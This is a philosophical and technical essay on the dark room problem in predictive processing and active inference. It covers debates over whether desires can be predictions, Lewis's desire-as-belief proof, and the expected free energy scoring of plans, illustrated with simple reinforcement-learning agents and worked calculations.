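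### Inadequate or intractable

Klein argues that attempts to solve the dark room problem with predictive coding, the scheme in which the brain passes on only its errors, are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone use an example from Klein that shows how fixing one fault might introduce the other. Suppose a woman's brain contains the unrevisable prediction "I drink water when I'm thirsty". This is simple enough to be innate, but it is false of people who are fasting or on hunger strike, or who learn that the water is unsafe. Adding exceptions makes the prediction more accurate, but the list has no obvious end, and some exceptions, such as the rules of a religious fast, are not innate.

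A defender can drop the word "unrevisable" and say that the fasting woman still predicts drinking, but another prediction temporarily outranks it. Defenders explain the hunger striker the same way. This avoids the list of exceptions, but the brain then has to work out the right ranking for each new situation, which is now most of the difficulty. Klein compares this to the simplest universal computers, which have very few working parts and can compute anything, but only if someone encodes the input in an extremely complicated way.

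Klein also warns against taking one common statement of the theory literally. If people perceive their brain's best current prediction, and they are moved by predicting the goal, then a thirsty woman would walk to the kitchen because she hallucinated that she was already drinking. The theory avoids this problem if she predicts her actions instead, because she can then perceive both her thirst and her progress accurately.

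Klein accepts that the free energy principle might escape the dark room problem, but thinks it would do so only as an idealisation, useful but literally false, like a frictionless plane. He is more hopeful about real creatures, whose motivational states might take many forms consistent with the principle, including some located in the body. If he is right, the principle can survive as a general description, and the details of a given animal will explain why it leaves the room.

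### Explaining behaviour by self-prediction

Sun and Firestone object to the obvious answer, that anyone who stayed in the room would get hungry, because hunger in a dark room is highly predictable. They quote Klein's remark that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". A man lying there could easily forecast his growing hunger and his death. Minimising error would make him leave only if his brain kept predicting a full stomach despite his more accurate forecasts.

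Friston had suggested elsewhere that creatures make predictions about themselves, including the prediction that they don't occupy dark rooms. Sun and Firestone grant that this solves the problem as stated, because a creature that predicts it will leave a dark room reduces error by leaving. But they worry that the solution has a drawback, which they explain by comparison with behaviourism, the attempt to explain behaviour without appealing to inner mental states.

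The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that people do things because of reinforcement, which roughly means that they repeat what has brought them rewards. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and play music when nobody is there to reward them. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or too flexible to explain anything, since it could fit any behaviour. Sun and Firestone think that self-prediction faces the same dilemma. A theorist who says that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still could explain sitting down equally well by saying that people predict they will sit.

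The comparison is a fair warning about explanations invented after the event, but it doesn't show that self-predictions can never explain behavior. If a psychologist could measure a person's predictions beforehand and change them, "she left because she predicted leaving" could turn out false in a particular case, and would be informative when true.

### Optimism and curiosity

In "Controlled Optimism", one of two replies from 2020, Van de Cruys and colleagues propose that animals stubbornly predict good outcomes, which would drive a starving animal out of the room to look for food. They grant that this confidence is unwarranted at first and "not classically rational", but follow William James in arguing that the evidence for a belief sometimes appears only after someone has adopted it.

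They also offer some evidence from outside the theory. Confidently expecting pain relief can reduce the response to pain as far down as the spinal cord, and the effect varies when experimenters change how confident people are. People who expect too much are soon disappointed and become less confident. Depression seems to go with both greater realism and weaker motivation, which would make sense if motivation depended on optimism.

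The pain studies are the better evidence, because the experimenters control people's confidence rather than inferring it from behavior. They show that an expectation can change the body's responses, but not that the wish for relief is itself an expectation. Presumably everyone in the studies wanted relief, including those who had little confidence in it. The link with depression fits a Humean account just as well, since a person might lose both her optimistic beliefs and her desires.

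In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that a creature that leaves the room meets more surprises at first, but learns about the world and can avoid larger errors later. They express this mathematically with expected free energy, a score for plans that rewards gaining information, and say that models built on it make testable predictions about such things as eye movements. Their argument depends on the idea that staying in the dark room may minimise surprise now but lead to more of it later. This is hard to reconcile with Friston's claim, made to Clark in 2012, that a creature minimises its average free energy by minimising it at every moment.

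They write that their approach may not explain "in the details" why people ride rollercoasters and read poetry. They don't count this as a failure, since they regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing hypotheses, not as a hypothesis that an experiment could test.

### What counts as optimistic

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add to the dark room a drip that supplies the right nutrients, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. This "Homeostatic Room" fulfils every prediction about blood sugar and temperature, but they think people would still leave. A defender of predictive processing can add predictions about seeing friends and going for walks, but these look very much like a list of what people want.

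They also argue that optimism presupposes desire, because to predict optimistically is to predict that one will get what one wants. Most people would consider a feast with friends an optimistic prediction, but an ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation. The way some researchers use the word "surprise" raises the same suspicion. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) states that in active inference the word means both unexpected and undesirable.

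This argument proves less than Sun and Firestone suggest. An observer may need to know what the ascetic wants before calling her prediction optimistic, but her brain only has to contain a firm prediction of solitude, without labelling it optimistic. The ascetic does show that evolution can't have supplied the whole list, so defenders have to explain how she came to predict solitude firmly when her neighbours predict a feast.

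Pessimistic predictions are a bigger problem for the idea that desires are predictions, because people often try to prove their own predictions wrong. A man going out for the evening predicts, from experience, that he will drink too much, so he takes less cash and asks his friends to watch him. If predictions fulfil themselves, his should make him drink more, and his friends, who now expect it too, should encourage him.

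Defenders can partly answer this by appealing to the model's expectations about when to act on an error and when to revise the prediction. The man's model might mark "I will drink too much" as a forecast to revise and "I will wake up without a headache" as a prediction to fulfil. But a model that marks its predictions this way still distinguishes expecting from wanting, even though it stores both as predictions.

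Sun and Firestone argue against Seth and colleagues that "the long run" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and that a theorist who may choose among these can fit nearly any result. They also doubt that learning explains enough, because people reread poems they know by heart, and a dying patient may take a long-planned trip that can hardly improve her future predictions. They cite Clark, who had acknowledged that the human drive for self-actualisation is the hardest form of the problem.

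Sun and Firestone accept that experiments may be unable to refute a framework. They say that reinforcement is not a hypothesis, but that it was possible to refute the claim that reinforcement accounts for everything people do. They take the same view of prediction. This distinction seems right. Experiments cannot refute the free energy principle taken as mathematics, and for that reason no success of the mathematics can show that a person's desires are predictions. That claim needs evidence about people. Sun and Firestone note that their opponents raise similar objections to belief-desire psychology. For example, Van de Cruys and colleagues think it is circular to say that people do charitable things because they want to act charitably.

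### The price of sending only errors

*Predictive Processing* (Klein, 2020), an archived but unpublished letter about the exchange, shifts the argument from whether prediction could explain motivation to whether it would be a practical way for a brain to work. When a woman opens her front door and sees an elephant, on the standard account the higher levels of her brain receive only the error in their prediction. If the error signal is just "wrong", it can be small, but her brain has to guess again and again, and that delay is dangerous if the animal is a lion. If the signal is detailed enough to specify the elephant, her brain could have sent that description upwards in the first place and skipped the prediction.

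The argument is weaker for ordinary scenes. A brain whose predictions are usually right has almost no error to send, so it can send much less on average even if an unexpected elephant requires a lot of signalling. Video compression works in a similar way, by storing mainly the changes between frames. But an animal's predictions are most wrong in emergencies, when it most needs to act. Klein accepts that predictive models have succeeded in the control of movement, in learning from errors about reward, and in early vision, but he objects to the assumption that this success will carry over to motivation.

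### Agents that minimise surprise

Thornton had expected computer simulations to settle the argument eventually. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple test of the idea that an agent acts only to avoid surprise. The agent keeps a running model of the situations it has met so far in the current game. After each step, it receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that its model gives to the new situation, so familiar situations earn a reward near zero and surprising ones earn far less. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then finds the actions that earn the most reward over the whole game. The agent never learns the game's score or purpose.

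In Tetris, blocks pile up and fill the board unless the player clears them. After training, the surprise-minimising agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained directly on the game's penalty for losing. Agents that sought novelty got worse over time because they made new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows. In the shooting game Doom, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid that started sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge.

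Another environment was closer to the dark room debate. Enemies chased the agent through a maze with a safe room at the far end, behind doors that moved from game to game. The trained agent accepted more surprise early on, while it searched for the doors, and so had much less later. This supports Seth and colleagues' claim that taking the long term into account can justify leaving a predictable place. But Berseth and colleagues had to add a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations during training, because the agent did not discover the safe room by minimising surprise alone.

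Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because disorder increases in them unless the agent acts to prevent it. In static environments, they said, an agent might find trivial ways to keep surprise low. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) later confirmed this in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*. They put Berseth's agent in a set of rooms, some empty and some full of randomly flashing lights, and it stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall. In several video games it hid from its enemies and scored poorly, though it did best of all the methods in Freeway, where avoiding surprise mostly means not being hit by cars.

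Fickinger and colleagues also proved that, in a certain class of environments, this is the best an agent can do by its own lights. They assume that no two situations ever produce the same observation. The total variety in what an agent observes is then the sum of two quantities:

variety of observations = average variety within each situation + variety of situations visited

An agent can reduce the second quantity to zero by staying in one place, and make the first as small as possible by choosing the least variable place. Fickinger and colleagues define a dark room as such a place. An agent that maximises variety can instead get stuck in front of a screen of random static. To address both problems, Fickinger and colleagues had two policies take turns controlling one body, one seeking surprise and the other avoiding it. The policy that avoided surprise eventually learned to go into the dark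 room and shut the door, so that its opponent would have trouble getting out.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) found the same split in simpler worlds. An agent that minimised surprise caught butterflies that moved at random, since a caught butterfly no longer moves, but it stood still in an unchanging maze. An agent that sought surprise solved the maze but left the butterflies alone. A third agent switched between the two aims, choosing the one that let it change the amount of surprise more than random behaviour would. It did well in both worlds, but avoiding surprise was no longer its only aim.

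These programs learn from rewards and are not models of a brain, so they can't show how animals work. They do show that the dark room problem can occur in practice. An agent that bases its expectations only on what it has encountered, and acts only to encounter more of the same, behaves cleverly while its surroundings keep disturbing it but does nothing once the disturbances stop. Animals explore even when they are safe and fed, so the bare claim that creatures minimise surprise is false of them.

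Richer versions of the theory escape this result, but they need a source of suitable expectations, as one of Berseth and colleagues' experiments shows. Before a game of Tetris began, the experimenters filled the agent's memory with a pattern of blocks they had chosen, such as a checkerboard. The agent then arranged the falling blocks to resemble it. The algorithm was the same and the agent still only minimised surprise, but it now had a goal, which came from the experimenters. Evolution may have given animals expectations of warmth and food in a similar way, but it can't have given a student the expectation of working in a hospital. A theory that treats her ambition as a prediction therefore has to explain how she acquired that expectation.

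## Can a creature made only of predictions learn to want something new?

A student who has never thought about medicine may want to be a doctor a year later, and she may lose interest the year after that. If her wants are predictions, both changes have to come about the way predictions change, through evidence. Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, argues that this can't work. As Junker and colleagues report it, the argument goes roughly as follows:

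1. A prediction can drive action only if it resists the evidence against it.
2. Creatures sometimes learn that an action is no longer worth taking, and the prediction behind that action then has to change.
3. The theory has one rule for changing predictions, Bayesian updating, and this rule can't make the same prediction both resist evidence and give way to it.
4. So the theory can explain how predictions drive action or how creatures learn what to pursue, but not both.

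Klein again uses the example of thirst, this time with contaminated water. Suppose a woman drank on nine of the ten occasions when she was thirsty, and her brain uses that tally to predict, with a probability of 0.9, that she drinks when she is thirsty. She then gets lost in a desert and is thirsty on 90 more occasions without finding a drink. The probability falls to 9 in 100, which is unlikely to keep her searching.

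A longer tally would protect her. If she had started with 9,000 drinks on 10,000 occasions, the desert would have lowered the probability only to 0.89. But suppose she is at home with this longer tally and learns that her tap water is contaminated. Each time she is thirsty and leaves the tap alone, the tally gains an occasion without a drink, just as it did in the desert. After 90 occasions her brain still predicts, with a probability of 0.89, that she will drink the water. Her brain should keep the prediction after the desert but not after the contamination, and the tally is the same in both cases.

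### Why exceptions don't scale

An exception for contaminated water would have to keep her away from the tap. It would also have to let evidence of a dirty tap, but not of a dry desert, revise the prediction. Junker and colleagues point out that ordinary Bayesian updating can't do this, because it would let both revise the prediction.

Exceptions also interact. Contaminated water may be fine if she boils it, but not if the contaminant is lead, and someone dying of thirst might be better off drinking it anyway. If there are 20 circumstances that can each hold or not, there are just over a million combinations (2²⁰), and the list might need an entry for each. If she could instead give each circumstance a value and add the values up, she would need only 20 numbers. Simple addition doesn't always give the right answer, but a sum with some corrections is still far shorter than the list.

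Junker and colleagues say that a Humean can handle this case more easily, because she can keep her other beliefs and update her desires so that she strongly prefers drinks from the shop. They conflate two kinds of change that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey distinguished. As *Supposition and Choice* explains, the expected value of an option can change because the person's beliefs change or because her underlying values do. Learning that the water may be contaminated changes a belief. The man who valued clean water at 10 and illness at −90 gave his tap a one in ten chance of making him ill, so its expected value was zero. If a news report raises the chance to one in two, the expected value falls to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, but his underlying values stay the same.

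A defender of predictive processing can copy this solution. The woman's stubborn prediction could be that she is healthy and has enough water in her body, with no mention of taps. She then uses her model of the world to work out which actions would make that prediction true, and news about the tap changes the answer. The stubborn prediction stays the same while the ordinary ones respond to evidence, so Klein's example is less damaging than it looks. Klein's argument is stronger when the underlying values change, as when someone comes to enjoy a taste she used to hate. Then the stubborn prediction itself has to change, and the defender still has to explain how it could.

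### Lewis on believing that something is good

Klein builds on the work of David Lewis, who thought that no belief requires any particular desire. In *Desire as belief* (first published in 1988), Lewis (1999) imagines a department choosing between two philosophers. Neiss is an old friend and pleasant company, while Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. A voter reluctantly chooses Meane because she believes it would be good for Meane to get the job. An anti-Humean would say that her belief has moved her against her desires. Lewis replies that some desires are "cold". The voter takes no pleasure in the thought of hiring the best candidate, but she still wants to do it.

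The anti-Humean could answer that this cold desire is simply the belief under another name. Lewis turned that answer into an exact claim, the desire-as-belief thesis, which holds that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes that it would be good:

V(A) = C(A°)

Here V(A) is how strongly she desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. C is her degree of belief, and A° is the proposition that A would be good.

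Lewis argued that the thesis conflicts with the plausible rule that learning A is true should not change how much a person values A. This is because that value, V(A), already measures how good things would be if A were true. It is an average over the ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is given A, and learning A doesn't change those weights.

Lewis gave a simple proof of the conflict in *Desire as belief II* (1999), first published in 1996, and Campbell (2017) goes through it step by step in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*. For example, let A be "Meane gets the job", and suppose the voter starts with no idea whether A is true or whether it would be good. A well-informed colleague then tells her that either Meane has the job, or it would be good if Meane had it, or both. Later she learns that Meane does have the job.

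| | At first | After the hint | After learning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meane has the job, and this is good | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Meane has the job, and this is not good | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Meane lacks the job, but having it would be good | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Meane lacks the job, and having it would not be good | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Belief that A would be good** | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The hint rules out the fourth possibility, and Bayesian updating shares its probability among the other three. Her belief that A would be good rises to 0.67, and, according to the thesis, so does her desire for A. When she learns that A is true, both fall to 0.5. Learning A has therefore changed how much she values it, which the rule forbids. Lewis kept Bayesian updating and rejected the thesis.

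In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) blame hints of this kind, which mix a fact about the job with a judgement of value. If the voter's beliefs about what happens are independent of her beliefs about what is good, purely factual news never changes her view of what is good, and the thesis and the rule are compatible. After a mixed hint, the two sets of beliefs are no longer independent, but then the rule loses its appeal. In their example, someone who is good at the high jump and bad at sprinting would prefer jumping to count for more in deciding who is a good athlete. If she learned that she was about to sprint well, she might reasonably prefer sprinting to count for more.

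Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, try to escape Lewis's proof by appealing to the meaning of "good". The proof assumes that A° stays the same proposition while the voter's beliefs change. But on some theories of ethics, what "good" means depends on the speaker's state of mind. For a subjectivist, "this is good" means something like "I approve of this", so when the voter's state of mind changes, the same words may express a different proposition, and the proof no longer works. Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy, since for almost any strength of desire one can find some proposition that the person believes to the same degree. Hájek and Pettit answer that people hold these theories of ethics for reasons unrelated to the proof, so nobody has to invent a meaning of "good" to escape it.

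Campbell goes further and argues that the proof begs the question. If the thesis is true, the voter's belief that A would be good must equal her belief that something good happens, given A. Learning A can't change a belief that already assumes A, so her beliefs could never have the pattern in the table. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) recommends a different thesis to both Humeans and anti-Humeans, that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. If hiring Meane has an even chance of being worth 10 or 2, the voter should desire it to degree 6. This thesis is consistent with decision theory.

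So Lewis's proof excludes one exact thesis, and philosophers still dispute whether it does even that. It also addresses a different view from Klein's argument. Lewis discussed the belief that something would be good, whereas predictive processing identifies desires with predictions of what will happen. People can predict rain without any view about whether it would be good.

Putting predictions into Lewis's equation gives V(A) = C(A), which is absurd. Someone who thought she had a 30 per cent chance of promotion would want it to degree 0.3, and on hearing that she had got it would want it to degree 1. But defenders of predictive processing identify desires only with certain firmly held predictions, so they don't accept that V(A) = C(A), and the proof doesn't refute them. Klein needs only Lewis's more general point that beliefs and desires can vary independently. A theory that explains both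 by the same kind of learning has to allow for this.

### An agent that learned to like holes

A theorist could deny that goals must resist revision and have the agent update them on evidence in the ordinary Bayesian way. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) simulated such an agent in *Active inference*. Their agent is an example of preference predictive processing, the version of the theory in which an agent scores its plans against a separately stored distribution of preferred outcomes.

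The agent moves around a three-by-three grid representing a frozen lake. One square has a Frisbee and another has a hole. The agent starts in a corner and has at most 15 moves, and it stays put once it reaches the Frisbee or the hole. Sajid and colleagues first gave it fixed preferences, under which finding the Frisbee was about 3,000 times as probable as falling in the hole. With the Frisbee always in the same place, it scored 99.9 out of 100 on average. An agent with no preferences and no way to learn any scored 50, because it ended up in the hole as often as at the Frisbee.

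They then took the preferences away and let the agent learn its own. The agent treated its score, which could be positive, negative or neutral, as just another observation, and kept a count for each value. Together the counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible sets of preferences. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) gives the updating rule for agents of this kind:

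new count = old count + learning rate × observation

The observation is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. The agent's preferred probability for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total count. Suppose all three scores start with a count of 1, so each has a preferred probability of one third. The agent then falls into the hole five times, with a learning rate of 1. If we count only where each attempt ends, the negative score now has 6 of the 8 counts, a preferred probability of 0.75, and the positive score has 1 of the 8, or 0.125. A plan that leads to the hole now matches the agent's preferences better than one that leads to the Frisbee.

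In some simulations the agent kept finding the Frisbee and came to prefer it. In others it met the hole first, kept ending up there, and came to prefer that. Sajid and colleagues describe this second agent as concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". When they let the agent learn the layout of the lake as well as its preferences, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. Junker and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent with this rule will learn to seek out obstacles if it meets them more often than its goal.

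Sajid and colleagues count an agent that hides in holes as a success, because they think an active inference agent succeeds if it settles into a consistent way of behaving and keeps it up. They grant that hiding would be undesirable to anyone who wanted the agent to solve a particular problem. Their position is coherent, but it depends on the holes being harmless. The simulated agent has no body to injure and no need to eat, so nothing in the simulation makes one consistent way of behaving worse than another. Learning this way would be dangerous for an animal that can starve, because if it learned to like whatever had happened to it most often, it would like hunger after a bad winter.

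### Spaghetti every night

Junker and colleagues move the agent to an Italian village with one restaurant. It doesn't know what the words on the menu mean, so at first it tries a different dish every evening. It then starts to learn its preferences by choosing at random and keeping a tally of what it orders. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. The tally makes it more likely to order spaghetti again, and each new order adds to the tally. Eventually it concludes that it is the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti, and it eats spaghetti for the rest of its life.

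Chance can have a large effect in a process like this. Suppose spaghetti is one of only two dishes, each with a starting count of 1, and the diner orders each dish with a probability equal to its share of the tally. Probability theorists call this set-up Pólya's urn, and have proved that spaghetti's eventual share of the orders is equally likely to be any fraction between none and all, regardless of how the food tastes.

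Junker and colleagues object that people often know whether they like a dish after one bite, that they can get tired of a favourite, and that they don't have to learn to dislike pain. These objections are right, though familiarity has some influence on liking. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere exposure effect, in which people like something more after encountering it repeatedly. But *Preferences need inferences* (Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors, 2022), which defends predictive processing, reports a large meta-analysis in which most studies found that liking rises for a while and then falls. A rule that only adds to counts could explain the rise, but it can't explain the fall on its own.

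The diner learns what to prefer from the same meals it uses to learn what the restaurant serves, so its preferences come to match its expectations. But people who eat in a bad canteen every day learn to expect bad food without coming to prefer it. Klein's dilemma returns in a new form. The agent couldn't acquire a new want when its predictions were stubborn. It acquires new wants easily once its predictions follow the evidence, but they are copies of its expectations.

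The problem remains open among people who build these agents. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compares ways of setting an agent's preferences in a grid world, but leaves learning preferences through Dirichlet counts to future research.

### Where a new want might come from

Defenders have better answers than counting, one of which is that the brain learns from context how much precision to give a prediction. "I am drinking from the tap" could have high precision in the woman's own kitchen and low precision in a hotel abroad, so she would drink from the tap at home but not in the hotel. If the brain can generalise from a few cases, it doesn't need a long list of exceptions.

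But the brain needs something to learn from. If precision measures reliability, the prediction of drinking should keep its high precision when the water is contaminated, because the tap still runs dependably and she can predict the feel of drinking just as well. Her brain has to lower that precision because the water would make her ill, even though the prediction is no less reliable. Illness is then acting as a value-like signal in addition to the predictions.

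Another answer relies on the hierarchy of predictions. The student firmly predicts that people will respect her. When she learns that people respect doctors, she comes to predict that she will become one. No separate signal is necessary, because the new want is a means to something she already wanted, and ordinary learning about the world can produce it. This explains many ambitions well. However, the predictions at the top of the hierarchy now function as fixed values, since they determine what counts as a means and don't respond to the evidence.

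The hierarchy less easily explains how people come to want things for their own sake. Suppose the student takes up medicine to win respect, and ten years later would go on treating patients even if nobody respected her. A defender could say that she had always predicted, at a deeper level, that she would be useful to others. But then evolution would have had to supply the beginnings of everything anyone might come to care about.

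A person may also come to want something they previously had no concept of. *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision* argues that attempts to explain how brains acquire the structure of their models confuse acquiring new structure with adjusting numbers in a fixed set of possibilities. The paper isn't about preferences, but its criticism also applies to the agent on the frozen lake. That agent could change how strongly it preferred each of three scores, but it could never have acquired a preference for skating by counting.

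Bodily feedback is the most promising of the answers. On this account, the brain strengthens those of its other predictions that help fulfil the body's stubborn ones, such as normal blood sugar and a settled stomach. A dish gains priority if it brings the body closer to these states and loses priority if it makes the diner sick. This explains how one bad oyster can put someone off oysters for years. It also separates wanting from expecting. If a diner is served fish every night and it always makes her ill, she will increasingly expect fish but want it less.

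Feedback of this kind is a value-like signal because it sorts outcomes into better and worse regardless of how often they occur. A defender can fairly reply that it is still prediction error, since it is a mismatch between the predicted and actual state of the body. But an error about her stomach changes what the diner pursues as well as what she expects, whereas an ordinary error, such as finding lentils on the menu, changes only what she expects. In reinforcement learning, a signal that changes what an agent pursues is called a reward.

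This also shows that the third premise of Klein's argument is too strong. Junker and colleagues conclude that a creature probably needs a non-Bayesian rule for learning values. But a Bayesian reinforcement learner that Sajid and colleagues used for comparison learned where the reward was by keeping counts, which is Bayesian updating. It didn't start to prefer the hole, because it received a reward only at the Frisbee and couldn't change what counted as a reward. So the same updating rule can work for both beliefs and learned wants, if the wants have their own evidence. Klein's argument does exclude a creature that learns what to expect and what to want from the same evidence in the same way.

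Bodily feedback works well for oysters but is harder to apply to the student's choice between medicine and law, which doesn't affect her blood sugar. Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors suggest a source of value that isn't tied to the body. They deny that predictive processing has any "conventional concept of rewards, goals or values", and propose that people like things that let them make progress in reducing uncertainty. A subject that puzzles the student and then starts to make sense would become attractive to her even if it had never been a means to anything else. The rate of progress is a value-like signal because it ranks activities by something other than their likelihood, although the brain could calculate it entirely from its own prediction errors. It could explain why she falls in love with anatomy in her first year, but not why, thirty years later, she still cares about patients from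 whose illnesses she has nothing left to learn.

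## Does the mathematics of active inference really do without desires?

The agent on the frozen lake came to prefer holes because it updated its preferences in the same way as its beliefs. But it stored the two separately, unlike the car that simply expected to reach the summit. Junker and colleagues trace this separation to 2015, when Friston and others published what seems to be the first model in the tradition to score plans by their expected free energy. Despite this separation, Friston's group described goals and preferences as prior beliefs that action fulfils. The model is explicit enough that we can check this description against what each part does.

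### What A, B and C do

The standard version divides time into steps and the world into a finite number of hidden states. The agent can't observe a state directly, only outcomes that depend on it. Three tables of probabilities, which modellers call A, B and C, represent the situation:

- A describes what states look like. For each state it gives the probability of each outcome, such as the probability of smelling fruit when the orchard is ripe.
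- B describes what actions do. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state.
- C contains the preferred outcomes. It is also a probability distribution over outcomes, but it plays the part of a goal.

To choose what to do, the agent considers different plans, each a sequence of actions. For each plan, it uses B to predict the states it would pass through and A to predict what it would observe in them. It uses C only after making these predictions, to see how close the predicted observations are to the preferred ones.

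### Scoring a plan

A plan's score is its expected free energy, and a lower score is better. Sajid and colleagues write it as the sum of two terms:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

risk = the sum, over all outcomes, of Q(o) × ln[Q(o)/C(o)]

ambiguity = the sum, over all states, of Q(s) × H(s)

Q(o) is the probability of an outcome if the agent follows the plan, Q(s) is the probability of a state if the agent follows the plan, and C(o) is the preferred probability of the outcome. H(s), which depends on A, is the entropy of the outcomes that the state can produce.

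Risk measures how far the distribution of predicted outcomes is from the distribution of preferred ones. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It doesn't measure danger, so a perfectly safe plan can still have some risk.

Ambiguity measures how uncertain the outcome would be even if the agent knew the state. If an animal feels for fruit in a dark hole, and ripe fruit feels like fruit only 60 per cent of the time, the ambiguity is 0.67 nats. In daylight it might be zero. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, compare avoiding ambiguity to looking first under the streetlight for keys lost at night.

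Suppose that an animal can always tell whether it has food, so there is no ambiguity. Its C gives food a probability of 0.9 and no food 0.1. If it stays in its den it will have food with probability 0.1, and if it goes to the orchard, with probability 0.7:

risk of staying = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.76

risk of going = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.15

Going has the better score, but the animal doesn't always choose the better plan. In Sajid and colleagues' version, the probability of a plan is proportional to e^(−G/T), where G is its expected free energy and T is a temperature that controls how random the choice is. With a temperature of 1, the animal goes to the orchard with probability 0.86/(0.86 + 0.17) = 0.83. Halving the temperature raises this to 0.96.

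The temperature is the inverse of the precision of plans, which is separate from the precision of sensory signals. Junker and colleagues describe a dieter who can infer that eating cake would satisfy some of her preferences, but who eats something else because her plan to diet is more precise. On the older account, in which desires are stubborn predictions, she would have to predict stubbornly that she won't eat the cake. The newer account is more natural, since she can recognise the cake's appeal without acting on it, but it doesn't explain where the plan's high precision comes from.

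### The value of finding out

The same score can take another form, which looks more like a list of motives:

expected free energy = −(extrinsic value) − (information gain)

Extrinsic value is the average of ln C(o) over the outcomes the agent predicts. Information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. The two forms are equal because information gain is the entropy of the predicted outcomes minus the ambiguity. The agent learns most from an observation when many outcomes are possible and each indicates a different state.

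For the trip to the orchard, the extrinsic value is 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.76. The information gain is 0.61, which is the full entropy of a 70:30 chance because there is no ambiguity to subtract. The score is 0.76 − 0.61 = 0.15, as before.

If every outcome is equally preferred, extrinsic value is the same for every plan, and the agent goes wherever it expects to learn most. Sajid and colleagues regard this as an advantage over reinforcement learning, where an agent that only maximises reward has no reason to do anything when there are no rewards. They also mention other researchers' proposal for a different score, which subtracts the ambiguity term and produces agents that don't seek information. They keep the term because they want to model curious agents, so the curiosity is partly their choice and doesn't follow from the mathematics alone.

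An agent with a flat C has no preferences among outcomes, but it still acts. An anti-Humean could say that its beliefs alone motivate it. A Humean would reply that the scoring rule gives the agent a standing disposition to seek information, which is a desire to find things out even though no table contains it. The Humean reply is better, because two agents with the same A and B could differ in whether their scoring rule includes the term that rewards gaining information, and only the agent with that term would be curious. So the scoring rule, as well as C, can work like a desire.

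### Turning down certain food

Now suppose the animal can choose between two better plans. The first leads to food nine times in ten, and the second always does. The first matches C exactly, so its risk is 0, while the second has a risk of ln(1/0.9) = 0.105. The animal therefore prefers the first plan, even though it goes hungry one time in ten.

An agent that treated ln C as its utility would instead choose the certain food. It would value food at −0.105 and no food at −2.303, so its expected utility would be −0.105 with certain food and −0.325 with the other plan.

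| Chance of food | Risk | Expected ln C | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (stay) | 1.76 | −2.08 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 (go) | 0.15 | −0.76 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.105 | −0.105 | 0 |

The two agents disagree because risk includes a reward for uncertainty. Risk equals the expected value of −ln C minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, which is 0.33 nats for the nine-in-ten plan and zero for certain food. In terms of the second form, the animal values finding out whether it will eat, even though it could choose a plan that guarantees food.

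According to Sajid and colleagues, an agent that maximises reward tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an agent that matches a distribution divides its time among states in proportion to their probabilities. Matching reasonably describes someone who likes curry best but sometimes wants pasta, but it describes hunger poorly, because people don't want to go without food one day in ten for variety.

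The difference disappears if all available plans have equally uncertain outcomes, because the entropy then cancels out of the comparison. It also shrinks as preferences become sharper. We can sharpen C by squaring its probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one, which raises the preferred probability of food from 0.9 to 0.988. Certain food then has a risk of 0.012 and the nine-in-ten plan has a risk of 0.127, so the animal takes the certain food. A plan with a 0.988 chance of food would still beat certain food. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that, in the limit of endless sharpening, the agent maximises expected reward first, and entropy and ambiguity only break ties.

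### Turning utilities into probabilities

The comparison between the two agents relied on a translation between utility and probability. For any finite set of outcomes, we can turn utilities into preferred probabilities as follows:

C(o) = e^(kU(o)) / (the sum of e^(kU) over all outcomes)

U(o) is the utility of the outcome, and k is a positive number that sets how sharp the preferences are. Taking logarithms reverses the translation, since ln C(o) is k × U(o) minus a constant. Sajid and colleagues say that the distinction between rewards and prior preferences is therefore, in one sense, false.

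The translation from utility to probability is not unique, because any positive k will do. For the man who valued tap water at 5 and bottled water at 10, the preferred probability of bottled water is 0.99 if k is 1 and 0.62 if k is 0.1. Multiplying his utilities by a positive number does not change his choices if he maximises expected utility. But if he matches C, k determines whether he wants bottled water almost always or about three times in five, so C contains information that his utility function does not.

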